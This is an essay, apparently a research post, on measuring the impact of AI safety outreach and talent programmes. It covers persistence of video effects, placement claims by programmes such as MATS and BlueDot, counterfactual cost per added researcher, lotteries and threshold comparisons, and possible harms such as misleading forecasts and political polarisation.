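A discussion group or a good newsletter can reach people repeatedly without anyone having to find them again. To see whether the relationship lasts, the organiser can count how many of the people who first came in October still come in January, April and the following October. Total attendance can hide a failure to keep people. If 30 people join each month and nearly all leave within two months, meetings can stay full while few people develop a lasting connection to the field.

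People who stay in a group were probably more interested from the start. To measure the group's own effect, an organiser with more suitable applicants than places can choose among them by lottery and, a year later, ask both those who got in and those who didn't about AI.

### Designing a follow-up study

A team that has run a randomised trial of its video already has two groups that were alike at the start, so it can run a follow-up study if it has permission to contact them again. Measuring the effect 10, 30 and 90 days after the video would distinguish the two patterns in the table.

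Quizzing the same people every time can distort the results. A quiz can remind people of the video or lead them to look up the answers, so someone who takes it on day 10 may do better on day 30 than someone who doesn't. The team can avoid this by randomly assigning each participant to one follow-up date, though it then needs more participants.

Keeping the control group is essential because public opinion about AI is changing quickly. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction rose from around 15% to 24%. In its 2026 update, the Observatory describes a further, faster rise and suggests that rapid progress in AI and the summer's widely reported incidents may have caused it. People who watched a video in May would probably have scored higher in September even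 if they had forgotten it.

A control group can also show that people learned the same thing elsewhere. Suppose that 40% of viewers and 30% of the control group reject the false belief in May, and 45% of both groups reject it in November. The gap has closed because the control group caught up, and viewers may not have forgotten anything. In that case, the video informed some people a few months sooner.

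#### Hiding the link between the surveys

Demand effects can return if participants can tell that the second survey comes from the same researchers, and they may remember their earlier answers. Coppock and his colleagues gave about half of those who returned after 10 days an unrelated distraction task to check for this. Broockman and Kalla presented their surveys as a separate study of public opinion, with no visible connection to the canvassers. A small team can approximate this with a neutral title and questions on several subjects. The team should get participants' consent to later surveys at the start and explain the connection at the end.

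#### People who drop out

Some participants will not return. In the op-ed study, 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants answered after 10 days and 69% after 30. At 30 days, the response rate was between 66% and 70% in all six groups, so reading an op-ed doesn't seem to have driven people away. But groups with similar response rates can still lose different kinds of people. If the video frightened some viewers into leaving, while the control group lost people who were bored, the remaining groups would no longer be alike.

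The team should compare the starting scores of the people in each group who returned. It should also recalculate the immediate effect for only those people, because otherwise a change in who answered could look like a change in beliefs. A cautious estimate for the whole group assumes that the video had no lasting effect on anyone who didn't return. If 69% return and the effect among them is 5 points, the cautious estimate is about 3.5 points.

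Losing participants also makes the study more expensive. The trial of the animation needed 350 people per group to detect a 10-point effect. If 69% of them return, the team has about 240 per group and can reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, so it could miss the original effect even if none of it had faded. To detect a 5-point effect, the team would need about 1,370 people per group on day 30, so it would have to start with about 2,000 per group. At the rates of pay used earlier, that would cost roughly $25,000, or two and a half times the animation's entire budget.

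Even large studies estimate persistence imprecisely, because they divide the later effect by the initial effect and both are uncertain. In the fact-check experiments, the uncertainty range for the 34% estimate was −7% to 76%. A small team would usually do better to share a follow-up study with other projects. Until it has one, it can check whether its plans still make sense if none of the effect remains after a month, and if half does.

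### Keeping a resource accurate and in use

A website can keep informing new people long after its first readers have forgotten it, if people still find it and it is still correct. Total views are a poor measure of this. Suppose a popular channel links to one site, which gets 50,000 visits in a week and then 500 a month, while another site gets 4,600 every month. Both have about 55,000 visits after a year. In the second year, if traffic holds steady, the first site will get 6,000 and the second will get about 55,000 again. A team should leave out the weeks around a launch and compare, for example, the third month with the twelfth.

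Returning users are a good sign for a newsletter or a course, but a weaker one for a reference site, where someone may get a complete answer in one visit. The site's most valuable returning users are probably teachers, journalists and advisers who send other people to it. Browser data won't identify them, so the team has to ask returning users in a short survey why they came back.

The number of independent sites that have added a link in the past year shows whether people still recommend the material. Older links are less useful, since a link from 2022 may remain on a page that nobody maintains. A link from a university reading list that the lecturer revises every autumn is better evidence than links from 20 old blog posts. Old links can also do harm if they keep sending readers to a page that is now wrong.

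To find such pages, a specialist could check the 30 most visited pages and a random 20 of the others every three months. The team should record the share of visits that go to accurate pages, which can be much lower than the share of pages that are accurate. For example, 90% of a site's pages could be accurate but get only 70% of the visits.

A page explaining how developers train an AI system may need few changes in two years, while a list of what the best systems can't do may be wrong within months. A page can also become wrong when researchers correct their own work. For example, any article that quoted the original fact-check figures now overstates how long corrections last, even if all its links still work.

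This checking costs money every year. To use illustrative figures again, if a site has 300 pages and each needs half an hour twice a year, the work takes 300 hours, or $15,000 at $50 an hour. With 60,000 visits a year, 70% of them to accurate pages, that is about 36 cents per visit to an accurate page. Funding only new articles makes the problem worse, because each one adds to the upkeep. AISafety.info has struggled to pay even a minimal staff. A team in that position can put its fast-changing claims on a few dated pages, keep those current, and take down the pages it can no longer check.

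Videos are harder to maintain because the team can't easily change a sentence in the middle of one. The team can add a correction to the description, but many viewers will never open the description. A video that people will still be watching in three years should therefore leave descriptions of the latest model's abilities to a linked page that somebody can edit.

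## Counting actions and finding what caused them

A letter to a representative is easier to count than a change of mind, because the software used to send it keeps a record. Finding out whether the person would have written anyway is usually much harder.

### Emails per view

In May 2025, Siliconversations, a fairly small YouTube channel, released a video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI, which takes about 17 seconds with ControlAI's online tool. Trazzi reports in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that viewers sent more than 2,000 emails and that the video had at most 80,000 views. That is at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

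Trazzi thinks the video did so well because the emails were its whole subject, whereas most videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link below. He compares it with an animation that Rational Animations made with ControlAI, which had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many. From talking to people at both organisations, he believes the animation led to far fewer emails, though he doesn't give the number. One email for every 700 views would have matched Siliconversations.

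The share of people who acted is probably lower than 2.5%, since one person can send several emails. In ControlAI's 2025 figures, about 30,000 people sent 160,000 messages, or roughly five each. If viewers of the Siliconversations video did the same, about 400 people wrote, which is 0.5% of views. The channels also have different audiences, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the repeated requests.

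Trazzi's alternative to the QAVM keeps its three weights and replaces minutes with actions:

*quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view*

Views multiplied by actions per view equals the number of actions, so the formula counts emails and weights them. With all three weights at 1, the Siliconversations video scores 2,000 whether it had 80,000 views or 8 million. This is a clear improvement for an email campaign, because nobody has to decide what a minute of attention is worth.

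The formula works badly for careers. Trazzi himself calls it a bit short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Suppose one video produces 500 emails this week and another leads two people to become researchers three years from now. The second video scores zero until then and only two afterwards, unless somebody decides how many emails a career is worth. A team can avoid choosing that number by reporting each kind of action separately, and it can also say how long it will keep counting each kind.

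Trazzi also suggests that 80,000 Hours and ControlAI publish how much traffic they get from each video that links to them. They probably have much of this information already, and it would be more useful than more argument about the weights.

### What BlueDot and MATS report about careers

BlueDot Impact tells prospective students that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role, or say how many graduates the figure is based on or what share responded. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to move into the field, and it is unclear whether a graduate living on one of these grants counts as having landed a role.

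The missing definition could make a large difference. BlueDot advertises more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of them would be more than 2,500 people. But 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers, an estimate that implies just under 1,000 graduates were in the field. There may be a simple explanation that outsiders can't check, such as the 25% covering only recent courses or including jobs in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches.

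MATS reported a higher figure when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. In its advertisement for the previous round, MATS applied the same 80% only to people who had graduated before 2025, which leaves out the graduates with the least time to find work.

An older survey is better documented. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these respondents, 78% described their current work as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Only 49% had a job or internship in it, while the other 29% were doing independent research, which could have been funded by a grant or by their own savings.

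A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 are known to have been working on alignment. The true share was between 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing so, and 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people with good news are more likely to reply. *Why our job placement numbers just went down a bit on purpose*, by Generation, a non-profit that trains people for work in 17 countries, reports that graduates without jobs were somewhat less likely to respond.

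Generation also shows that a training programme can get a survey response rate above 46%. At least 93% of the graduates it contacts in the first year complete its surveys. That falls to 73% after one to two years and about 55% after two to five. Tracking graduates costs less than 1% of what Generation spends per learner.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. An analysis of the results, published outside MATS's main website, gives no response rate. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The table in the analysis puts 83 to 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, but the text puts the share at 50 to 80% or more. Neither figure gives funders a usable placement rate until MATS explains the difference.

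Even a perfect survey of graduates would show only where they ended up, not whether the programme was the cause. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot and MATS. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. The programmes that estimated their own effect did so by asking participants.

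MATS's 2024 survey shows how little such answers establish. In it, 78% of alumni said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone who answers "possibly" may still think they would more likely have published anyway. Thirty percent would have come without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field. Coefficient Giving's surveys of career influences have the same weakness.

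ML4Good, which runs training camps in AI safety, said her post had nudged it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment has no comparison group either, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

### The cost of one more person in the field

Suppose that a programme spends $500,000 and ten of its graduates go on to work in AI safety. The figures here are illustrative. The programme could report a cost of $50,000 per placement. But if seven of the ten would have entered the field anyway, it added three people, and each cost about $167,000:

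*cost per added worker = total cost ÷ (entrants − those who would have entered anyway) = $500,000 ÷ (10 − 7)*

The cost per added worker depends heavily on how many entrants would have entered the field anyway, which nobody can observe. If eight would have, each added worker cost $250,000, and if nine would have, the only added worker cost $500,000. A programme that selects excellent applicants will tend to have many entrants, but also many who would have entered anyway, so it can have both a high placement rate and a high cost per added worker.

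The calculation also assumes that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the three jobs. If that is wrong for one job, the field gained two people for $250,000 each. A survey of graduates can't detect this. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of hiring, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. The only organisation she found that has come close to addressing this is 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements were people the employer was not otherwise considering.

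This calculation may still undervalue a programme that aims mainly at speed. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Suppose the seven in the example each started six months earlier because of the programme. That adds 3.5 years of work. If the three added workers stay for 20 years, they contribute 60 years, and the head start is about 6% of the total. If only the next three years matter, they contribute nine years at most, and the head start is 28% of the total. In that case, the programme's $500,000 paid for 12.5 years of work, at a cost of $40,000 per year.

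So a programme that claims to speed people up should measure how many months participants take to start their first job in the field, and compare that with the figure for similar people who didn't attend. In the 2024 survey, 24% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by at least a month, but that is again their own estimate.

### Several organisations, one researcher

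Suppose a student joins a university group, takes an online course and then enters a mentorship programme. She would have given up if any one of the three had been missing. The group spent $5,000 for each researcher it helped produce, the course $10,000 and the mentorship programme $85,000.

Each organisation can truthfully claim that there would be one fewer researcher without it. A funder who adds up their reports will therefore count three researchers, at $5,000, $10,000 and $85,000, instead of one who cost $100,000.

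Counterfactual claims can also undercount. If two similar courses were available and either would have been enough, neither gets credit, because she would have become a researcher without it. Yet the field would have lost her if both had closed. Even accurate counterfactual claims may therefore not add up to the true total, so better surveys alone won't solve the problem.

The right figure depends on the decision. If a funder is deciding whether to renew the course and knows that the group and the mentorship programme will continue, they can reasonably weigh $10,000 against the value of gaining one researcher. A funder who pays for all three has to use $100,000.

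When several funders want to divide the credit, they can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each organisation's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. In the example with three necessary steps, each organisation gets a third of the credit, and in the example with two interchangeable courses, each gets half. The shares always add up to one researcher. Funders still have to estimate counterfactuals, because the calculation requires knowing what would have happened with every combination of the organisations.

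Double counting people is much easier to prevent. Thomas-Walters reports that Chris Clay has assembled more than 600 alumni profiles across nine fellowships, and that the field-building organisation Kairos is building a database of participants and job applicants who agree to share their information. If several programmes together claimed 600 people in the field and the database contained 400 different names, funders would at least know that a third of the claims were repeats.

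### Public awareness since 2022

Programmes can identify their graduates, but a project that aims to change public opinion usually has only polls as evidence. The longest poll series on extinction is from the Existential Risk Observatory. It measures the share of Americans who, unprompted, include AI, robots or computers among three possible causes of human extinction. The shares below come from its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The margins assume 300 respondents in each wave, and the last date is approximate.

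| Wave | Share who name AI | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 3 |
| April 2023 | 12% | 4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 5 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 5 |

The latest rise is 10 percentage points. Its margin of error is larger than that of either wave, because both are uncertain:

*1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300) = 7.2 points*

The true rise was therefore probably between 3 and 17 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. There is weaker evidence that awareness is now growing faster. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by about 1.25 points a month afterwards. The difference of 0.8 has a margin of error of 1.1, so the pace may not have changed. The Observatory calls the acceleration somewhat speculative.

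These margins cover only chance in who answered. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, whose paid participants may follow technology more closely than other Americans. Some of them give careless or contradictory answers, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% would name AI, compared with the Observatory's 15% for Americans in April 2024. The countries differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the weighting.

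The question also limits people to three answers, so if they stop worrying about pandemics, more of them may name AI even though nobody has become more worried about it.

The poll can't show whether campaigns caused the rise. Campaigners were very active in these months, but AI incidents also filled the news in the summer of 2026, and no group of Americans saw only the campaigns or only the news. The Observatory suspects that the incidents and rapid progress in AI caused the rise, rather than the campaigns.

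A rough calculation makes it unlikely that any single project caused much of the rise in awareness. Ten percent of 260 million American adults is 26 million people. Suppose all 8.9 million views of 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 video came from different American adults, and a tenth of them started naming AI as a result. Even on these generous assumptions, the video would have added only 890,000 people, or about 0.3 percentage points. Campaigns may also have contributed indirectly, for example by giving journalists experts to quote when the incidents happened, but an evaluator would have to study the journalists to find out.

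### Tracked links and randomised requests

The easiest way to connect an action to a project is with a tracked link, which takes a few minutes to set up. The link is a web address with a different code for each video or page, so the course or email tool it leads to can count how many people arrived from each.

Tracked links miss people who watch a video on a phone and search for the course on a laptop a week later. They also credit an application entirely to the last link the person clicked, even if that person had already decided to apply. Asking "How did you first hear about us?" on the application form identifies some of the people the links miss, but the answers rely on memory and don't show who would have applied anyway.

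A campaign with its own website can learn more by randomising which page visitors see. For example, it could test Trazzi's explanation of the Siliconversations result. Half the visitors would get a general page about AI risk with a link to the email tool at the bottom, and the other half would get a page devoted entirely to writing to their representative. If 0.5% of visitors write after seeing the general page, the campaign needs about 4,700 visitors per group to detect an increase to 1%. It already has the visitors, so the test mainly needs a day or two of a programmer's time.

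This measures the effect of the request on people who have already reached the site. It can't show how many of them came because of the video, or whether the letters influenced anyone.

### Lotteries for places on a programme

Many career programmes are well placed to run experiments because they get far more suitable applicants than they can take. If 120 suitable people apply for 60 places, the organisers can draw lots for the places and compare how many of those admitted and how many of those turned away work in AI safety 18 months later.

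The effect may be too small for one programme to detect. Suppose the $500,000 programme had 60 participants, of whom ten (17%) entered the field and seven (12%) would have done so anyway. Detecting that difference would take about 760 people in each group, or 13 rounds of the programme. A programme that raised the share from 60% to 80% would need only about 80 per group. Most organisers don't know which case is closer to their own, and they would probably have to pool results with other programmes.

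Following people up is cheap by comparison. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's post suggested paying each rejected applicant $50 to answer a survey, which would cost $3,000 for 60 people. Payment also reduces the risk that the two groups reply at different rates, a serious problem in earlier research. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports tentative evidence that an online course and one-to-one advising calls had positive effects. But many participants never completed the later survey, especially in the control group, so differences in who replied could explain part of the apparent effect. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by looking up people's jobs on public LinkedIn profiles.

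The larger drawback is turning away people the organisers would have chosen. Kidd thinks this drawback would be too great for MATS. Its mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. He also expects human-level AI within a few years, and someone who believes this will be reluctant to weaken even one cohort for results that would take 6 to 18 months to arrive.

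Kidd's objection is strong against a lottery among all qualified applicants, but weaker against one for only the last places. MATS could admit everyone a mentor clearly prefers, then draw lots among applicants the mentors rank about equally. This would do little harm if the mentors really can't tell these applicants apart. Another commenter suggested giving those who lose the draw a certificate showing that they had qualified, which would make the lottery less unfair.

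However, a limited lottery can't measure the effect on the strongest applicants. Even in a full lottery, people who lose the draw may join a similar programme. The comparison then measures what this programme adds to a field that already has others. That is the right estimate for a funder deciding whether to renew the programme, but it would understate what all such programmes achieve together.

### Applicants just above and below the threshold

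Thomas-Walters prefers a method that doesn't change who gets in. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Applicants with 69 and 70 are nearly identical, but only those with 70 attend. If the share who later work in AI safety rises gradually with the score and then jumps at 70, the jump is an estimate of the programme's effect. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, has long been used in other fields, and Thomas-Walters cites studies of early-career research grants and of a programme for start-ups.

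The study can use applications from past years, so nobody has to wait 18 months for an answer. Using them requires either new consent from the applicants or a documented legal justification, because the programme collected the data for another purpose. Searching online for 200 people at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours and cost $2,500 at $50 an hour.

The threshold is less clear for some programmes. An analysis of MATS's selection process (MATS, 2026), which also appears outside its main website, describes about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. MATS used scores to choose about 600 for the final stage, where each mentor's group ranked its own applicants. About 120 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Each group set its own cutoff, so no single threshold separates those who got in from those who didn't.

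An evaluator could still make a rougher comparison between the 60 lowest-ranked people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list. The two groups may be fairly close in ability, because in three earlier rounds the information in applications explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants' work. But with groups of this size, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. A full regression discontinuity analysis would need considerably more people than a lottery to reach the same precision, because it has to separate the jump at the threshold from the gradual effect of the score.

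A commenter from ML4Good objected that a camp may admit 15 people but exist mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that comparing the 15th and 16th applicants doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so its effect on them may be smaller than it looks. This is a reasonable guess, but giving an exceptional researcher a six-month head start could be worth more than a mediocre researcher's whole career. The threshold comparison is much more useful for deciding whether a programme should take ten more people than whether it should exist.

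A programme may also be tempted to run a retrospective study privately and publish it only if the result is flattering. It should preregister the study, and whoever decides what counts as work in AI safety shouldn't know which applicants got in.

### Advertising in randomly chosen regions

A public campaign can choose at random where to advertise, as Rick Perry's campaign did with its television advertisements. Suppose a team divides part of a country into 40 regions of 500,000 adults each. It chooses 20 at random and buys 50,000 views of its animation in each of those. At $0.03 per view, the million views cost $30,000.

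The team then needs an outcome that it can count separately for each region. Emails to representatives are a better choice than a poll, because a tool that finds someone's representative has to know where they live, and the effect on beliefs would be too small for an ordinary poll to detect. In the Cambridge study of YouTube advertisements, at most 19% of people watched for 30 seconds. If the animation changed the beliefs of a tenth of such viewers, it would affect about 0.2% of adults in the region.

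Suppose a region normally produces 20 emails a month, and one in every 5,000 views leads to an additional email. The regions with advertising would then average 30 emails. Even if the monthly numbers typically differ by about 10 between regions for other reasons, 20 regions on each side would probably be enough to detect the increase. The team would also learn that each additional email cost $150, and might decide to spend the money differently.

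This design can't measure careers that begin years later, when people may have moved. It misses part of the effect if viewers share the video with friends in other regions, since the comparison regions would then produce more emails too. It also applies only to people who see an advertisement. Viewers who look for a video themselves may respond differently, so the result wouldn't show how many emails the Siliconversations video caused.

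### Working out who caused a law

A campaign can sometimes randomise political pressure, for example by drawing lots to decide which legislators its supporters write to first and then comparing how the legislators vote, much as researchers did with phone calls in Michigan. But a national law has no control group, and studies linking public opinion to policy can't show which campaign was responsible for a particular policy, so evaluators have to reconstruct what happened.

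Suppose the UK Parliament passes a law allowing ministers to shut down data centres in an emergency, as some MPs proposed in March 2026, and a group that briefed MPs claims it helped. An evaluator could test this claim using contribution analysis, a method developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne. The evaluator starts with the group's theory of change: the group briefs MPs, the MPs propose an amendment, the government worries about losing a vote, and ministers adopt a version of the amendment. The evaluator collects evidence for each step and then for rival explanations, such as an AI incident that alarmed ministers or civil servants having already drafted such a power. The evaluator then looks for the weakest part of the account, gathers more evidence about it and revises the conclusion.

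The result is a judgement about whether the group probably contributed. It does not support a numerical claim such as "the group caused half of the law".

In process tracing, the evaluator decides how much each piece of evidence should count by asking how likely it would be if the group had shaped the law, and how likely if it had not. In this illustration, the evaluator starts by assuming a 50% chance that the group shaped the law.

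| Evidence | Likelihood if the group shaped the law | Likelihood if it did not | Chance that it did, if the evaluator finds the evidence | Chance that it did, if the evaluator does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group met the drafters before they started writing | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| An early draft contains the group's own unusual wording | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

For the wording, for example, the chance is

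*0.5 × 0.40 ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%*

Early meetings are common, so finding one adds little support, but if there was none, that seriously weakens the claim. Evaluators call this a hoop test because the claim must pass it to remain plausible. Matching wording is a "smoking gun", which is strong evidence for the claim, but its absence doesn't show much, since a group can influence a law without anyone copying its text.

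A study of one law might need 25 interviews, at a day's work each, and two weeks of reading documents. That is about 280 hours, or $14,000 at $50 an hour. The evaluator also needs access to drafts and emails that governments may keep secret. Interviews are a poor substitute for these records because most people involved have a reason to exaggerate or hide a group's influence. Campaigners want credit, and a minister may prefer to say the idea came from the department.

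Process tracing also can't easily show whether Parliament would have passed a similar law a year later. If evaluators study only laws that passed, every method will make campaigning look more effective than it is. A funder should choose which campaigns to study before their bills come to a vote, so that the evaluator also has to explain the ones that fail.

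## Looking for harm

A project's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each person. If the average effect is harmful, a larger audience means more harm, even as views, watch time and cost per minute all improve. Suppose a video gives 2% of its viewers a new false belief. It misinforms 2,000 people if 100,000 watch it and 20,000 if 1 million do, but the second result looks ten times better when measured by reach alone.

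Some harms are also rare but severe, so even a good trial can miss them. If one viewer in 10,000 became seriously distressed, a video with a million viewers would seriously distress 100 people. A trial with 350 viewers would almost certainly include no one who reacted this way. When a harm never occurs among *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For 350 people, that is about 0.9%, or 8,600 of the million viewers.

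### Convincing people only that AI is powerful

In its 2023 funding application, AISafety.info's team described one way the site could do harm. It might convince people that AI is very powerful without also convincing them that it is hard to make safe. Someone convinced only of AI's power has good reasons to build it, invest in it or urge their government to get it before a rival does.

The figures in this example are illustrative.

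| What viewers believe about AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It will be very powerful | 30% | 50% |
| It will be very powerful and hard to make safe | 15% | 20% |
| It will be very powerful but not hard to make safe | 15% | 30% |

A team that asked only about power would report a gain of 20 percentage points. The group it least wanted to enlarge has doubled.

The main evidence that this happens is that *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The survey evidence is mixed. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, support for military AI was higher among people who saw AI as riskier, but in the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 surveys, support for military involvement did not rise after people read or watched the material. Neither study measured whether people wanted to build AI themselves.

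The risk is probably smaller now than in 2014, because few investors or ministers would still learn from a video that AI is powerful. The risk matters more for a project aimed at talented students who have not yet chosen a career.

### Sending people to the companies that build AI

80,000 Hours' AI 2027 video directed viewers to the organisation's career pages. Soon after the release, a commenter on Messinger and Floyd's announcement followed the links and found that three of the first five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The article on whether to work at such companies was much less prominent.

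The commenter, an academic who works on AI safety, argued that safety staff have often helped these companies ship products, and that universities have lost independent critics to the companies. Working with OpenAI's researchers on a report about trustworthy AI had made the commenter trust the company more. Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were writing contracts that could take equity away from former staff who criticised the company.

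A member of the job board's team replied that 80,000 Hours doesn't list jobs that advance AI capabilities at the leading companies, and lists only roles it expects to do good, though it may sometimes misjudge one. Another commenter would rather these jobs went to people who worry about the risk than to people who don't.

An evaluator can find out which jobs viewers take, but can't settle this disagreement. Suppose four viewers join AI companies, each worth *v* units, and ten take safety jobs elsewhere, each worth 1 unit. The total is 10 + 4*v*, which is negative only if *v* is below −2.5. The academic might put *v* that low, while 80,000 Hours presumably thinks it is positive. If the team reports the two groups separately, readers can apply their own value of *v*.

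Some precautions take almost no effort. The academic suggested keeping company jobs off the top of the list in the week of a release, marking them as high-risk, or making applicants go through the article first.

Field-building can also give influence to the wrong people. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives in the record of groups concerned with catastrophic risk. She still thinks the groups' overall effect has been very positive.

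### Simplifying a disputed forecast

Every short video leaves things out. An omission is misleading if knowing about it would change how viewers judge the main claim. Critics say *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video about AI 2027 that reached a very large audience, has omissions of this kind.

One critic commenting on 80,000 Hours' retrospective listed three missing caveats. The scenario depends on its authors' intuitions, so viewers who don't share them have little reason to accept its conclusions. Its timelines result largely from how the authors built their model, whatever data they put in. It also relies heavily on the research organisation METR's graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and other critics dispute METR's methods.

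The same critic thinks the video implies that most experts agree with the scenario. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AI with human-level general abilities. This is weaker evidence of disagreement with the scenario than it seems, because a researcher could doubt existing approaches and still expect somebody to find a better one soon. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' median dates for such AI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's. Many respondents may have changed their minds since, but the surveys are fair evidence of what experts thought shortly before the video came out.

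*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects more generally that a writer can shape a story to support almost any conclusion, and that improvised forecasting models are hardly better. For example, politicians who want a railway produce their own optimistic estimates of its costs and revenues.

Messinger and Floyd said they chose the scenario because a compelling story could attract people who didn't know or trust the channel. They thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on trust. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust than a model with its assumptions stated. Both could be right, because Messinger and Floyd were thinking about what makes people start watching, while the commenter was thinking about what gives them a reason to believe the video.

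The retrospective lists "too speculative" and "fear-mongering" among viewers' complaints, and mentions another critic's view that the video doesn't make an argument. It does not answer these criticisms in substance, but it does describe the team's checks, which include comments from colleagues and outside volunteers and approval from technical advisers. It also suggests that citing serious researchers helped the video succeed. This creates a temptation to overstate expert agreement, because viewers may find a video more credible if they think more experts agree with it.

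Defenders of the scenario can reply that it raises much the same policy problems whether AI automates research in 2026 or 2033. That seems right for a legislator, but the date matters a great deal to a student deciding whether to finish a degree.

The dispute is partly testable. The first critic asked whether viewers finish the video knowing how much the scenario depends on its authors' intuitions. 80,000 Hours could show the video to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone whether most AI researchers expected events to move that fast. If viewers answered less accurately than the control group, the video would be misleading on that point, even if each sentence in it was accurate.

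### When a dated forecast fails

A project can lose its audience's trust if it becomes known for a prediction that turns out to be wrong, even if the forecast was reasonable. AI 2027 presented 2027 only as a plausible year, and none of its authors had it as their median estimate. If a perfectly calibrated forecast had given the scenario a 20% chance of happening on time, there would still be an 80% chance that it didn't. Viewers who remembered the scenario as a prediction would then think it had been wrong.

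The evidence of lost credibility is anecdotal so far. One critic showed the video to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. A commenter on the announcement compared such stories to climate activists' claims that everyone will die by 2030. The video's title doesn't include a date, though the scenario's name does.

A team could study this before 2028 with a trial. It could show everyone the video, tell a random half that the scenario's authors now expect the events several years later, and then ask everyone how much they trust the channel. If the half who were told trust it much less, the team could add the probability to the script or tell the story without a date.

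A wrong forecast can do more damage if people act on it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that even a well-argued, democratically enacted pause could do harm if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped the economy or medical research. An evaluator who counts a new law as a success should therefore say how much harm the law would do if the forecast behind it were wrong.

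### Political polarisation

If one party adopts AI risk as its own issue, voters in the other may reject it for that reason. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that this had happened to climate change in America, and that his movement had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

Research on climate communication suggests how polarisation could happen. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) examined decades of American news coverage and found that messages from Democratic politicians were common, and that Republicans tended to become more sceptical of climate change after them. The finding applies fairly well to AI in one respect, because prominent politicians who warn about extinction, such as Sanders and Casar, are on the left. But it concerns politicians rather than educational videos, so a channel might polarise its audience mainly through the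 politicians it features.

American voters don't seem to have split by party yet. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi quotes polling by David Shor that found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after the pollster mentioned the risk from China. But thezvi says the lawmakers now rushing to learn about the risk from AI are especially, though not only, Democrats.

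The subject has become political. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife initially promised $50 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. He is reportedly withdrawing his support after a backlash. This doesn't show that information projects caused the conflict, since companies have their own reasons to oppose regulation.

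Complaints from both sides are a poor test of neutrality, because a video that made the two sides more hostile to each other would draw the same complaints. The 80,000 Hours team took some comfort from such complaints about its MechaHitler video, which some commenters found too hard on Musk and others too soft.

A better test is to measure a video's effect separately for supporters of each party. This is expensive, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. The trial of the animation would need about 1,400 people per group, instead of 350, to detect a 10-point difference in its effect between two equally large parties.

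### Distress

People who learn that AI might kill them, and that they can do little about it, may become anxious or hopeless. After watching the AI 2027 video, one commenter said they felt dread and were worried about its effect on YouTube's younger viewers, some of whom will not graduate until after 2027. Another had avoided the scenario for the sake of their mental health but found that the presenter's manner helped them through the dark material, so tone may matter as well as content.

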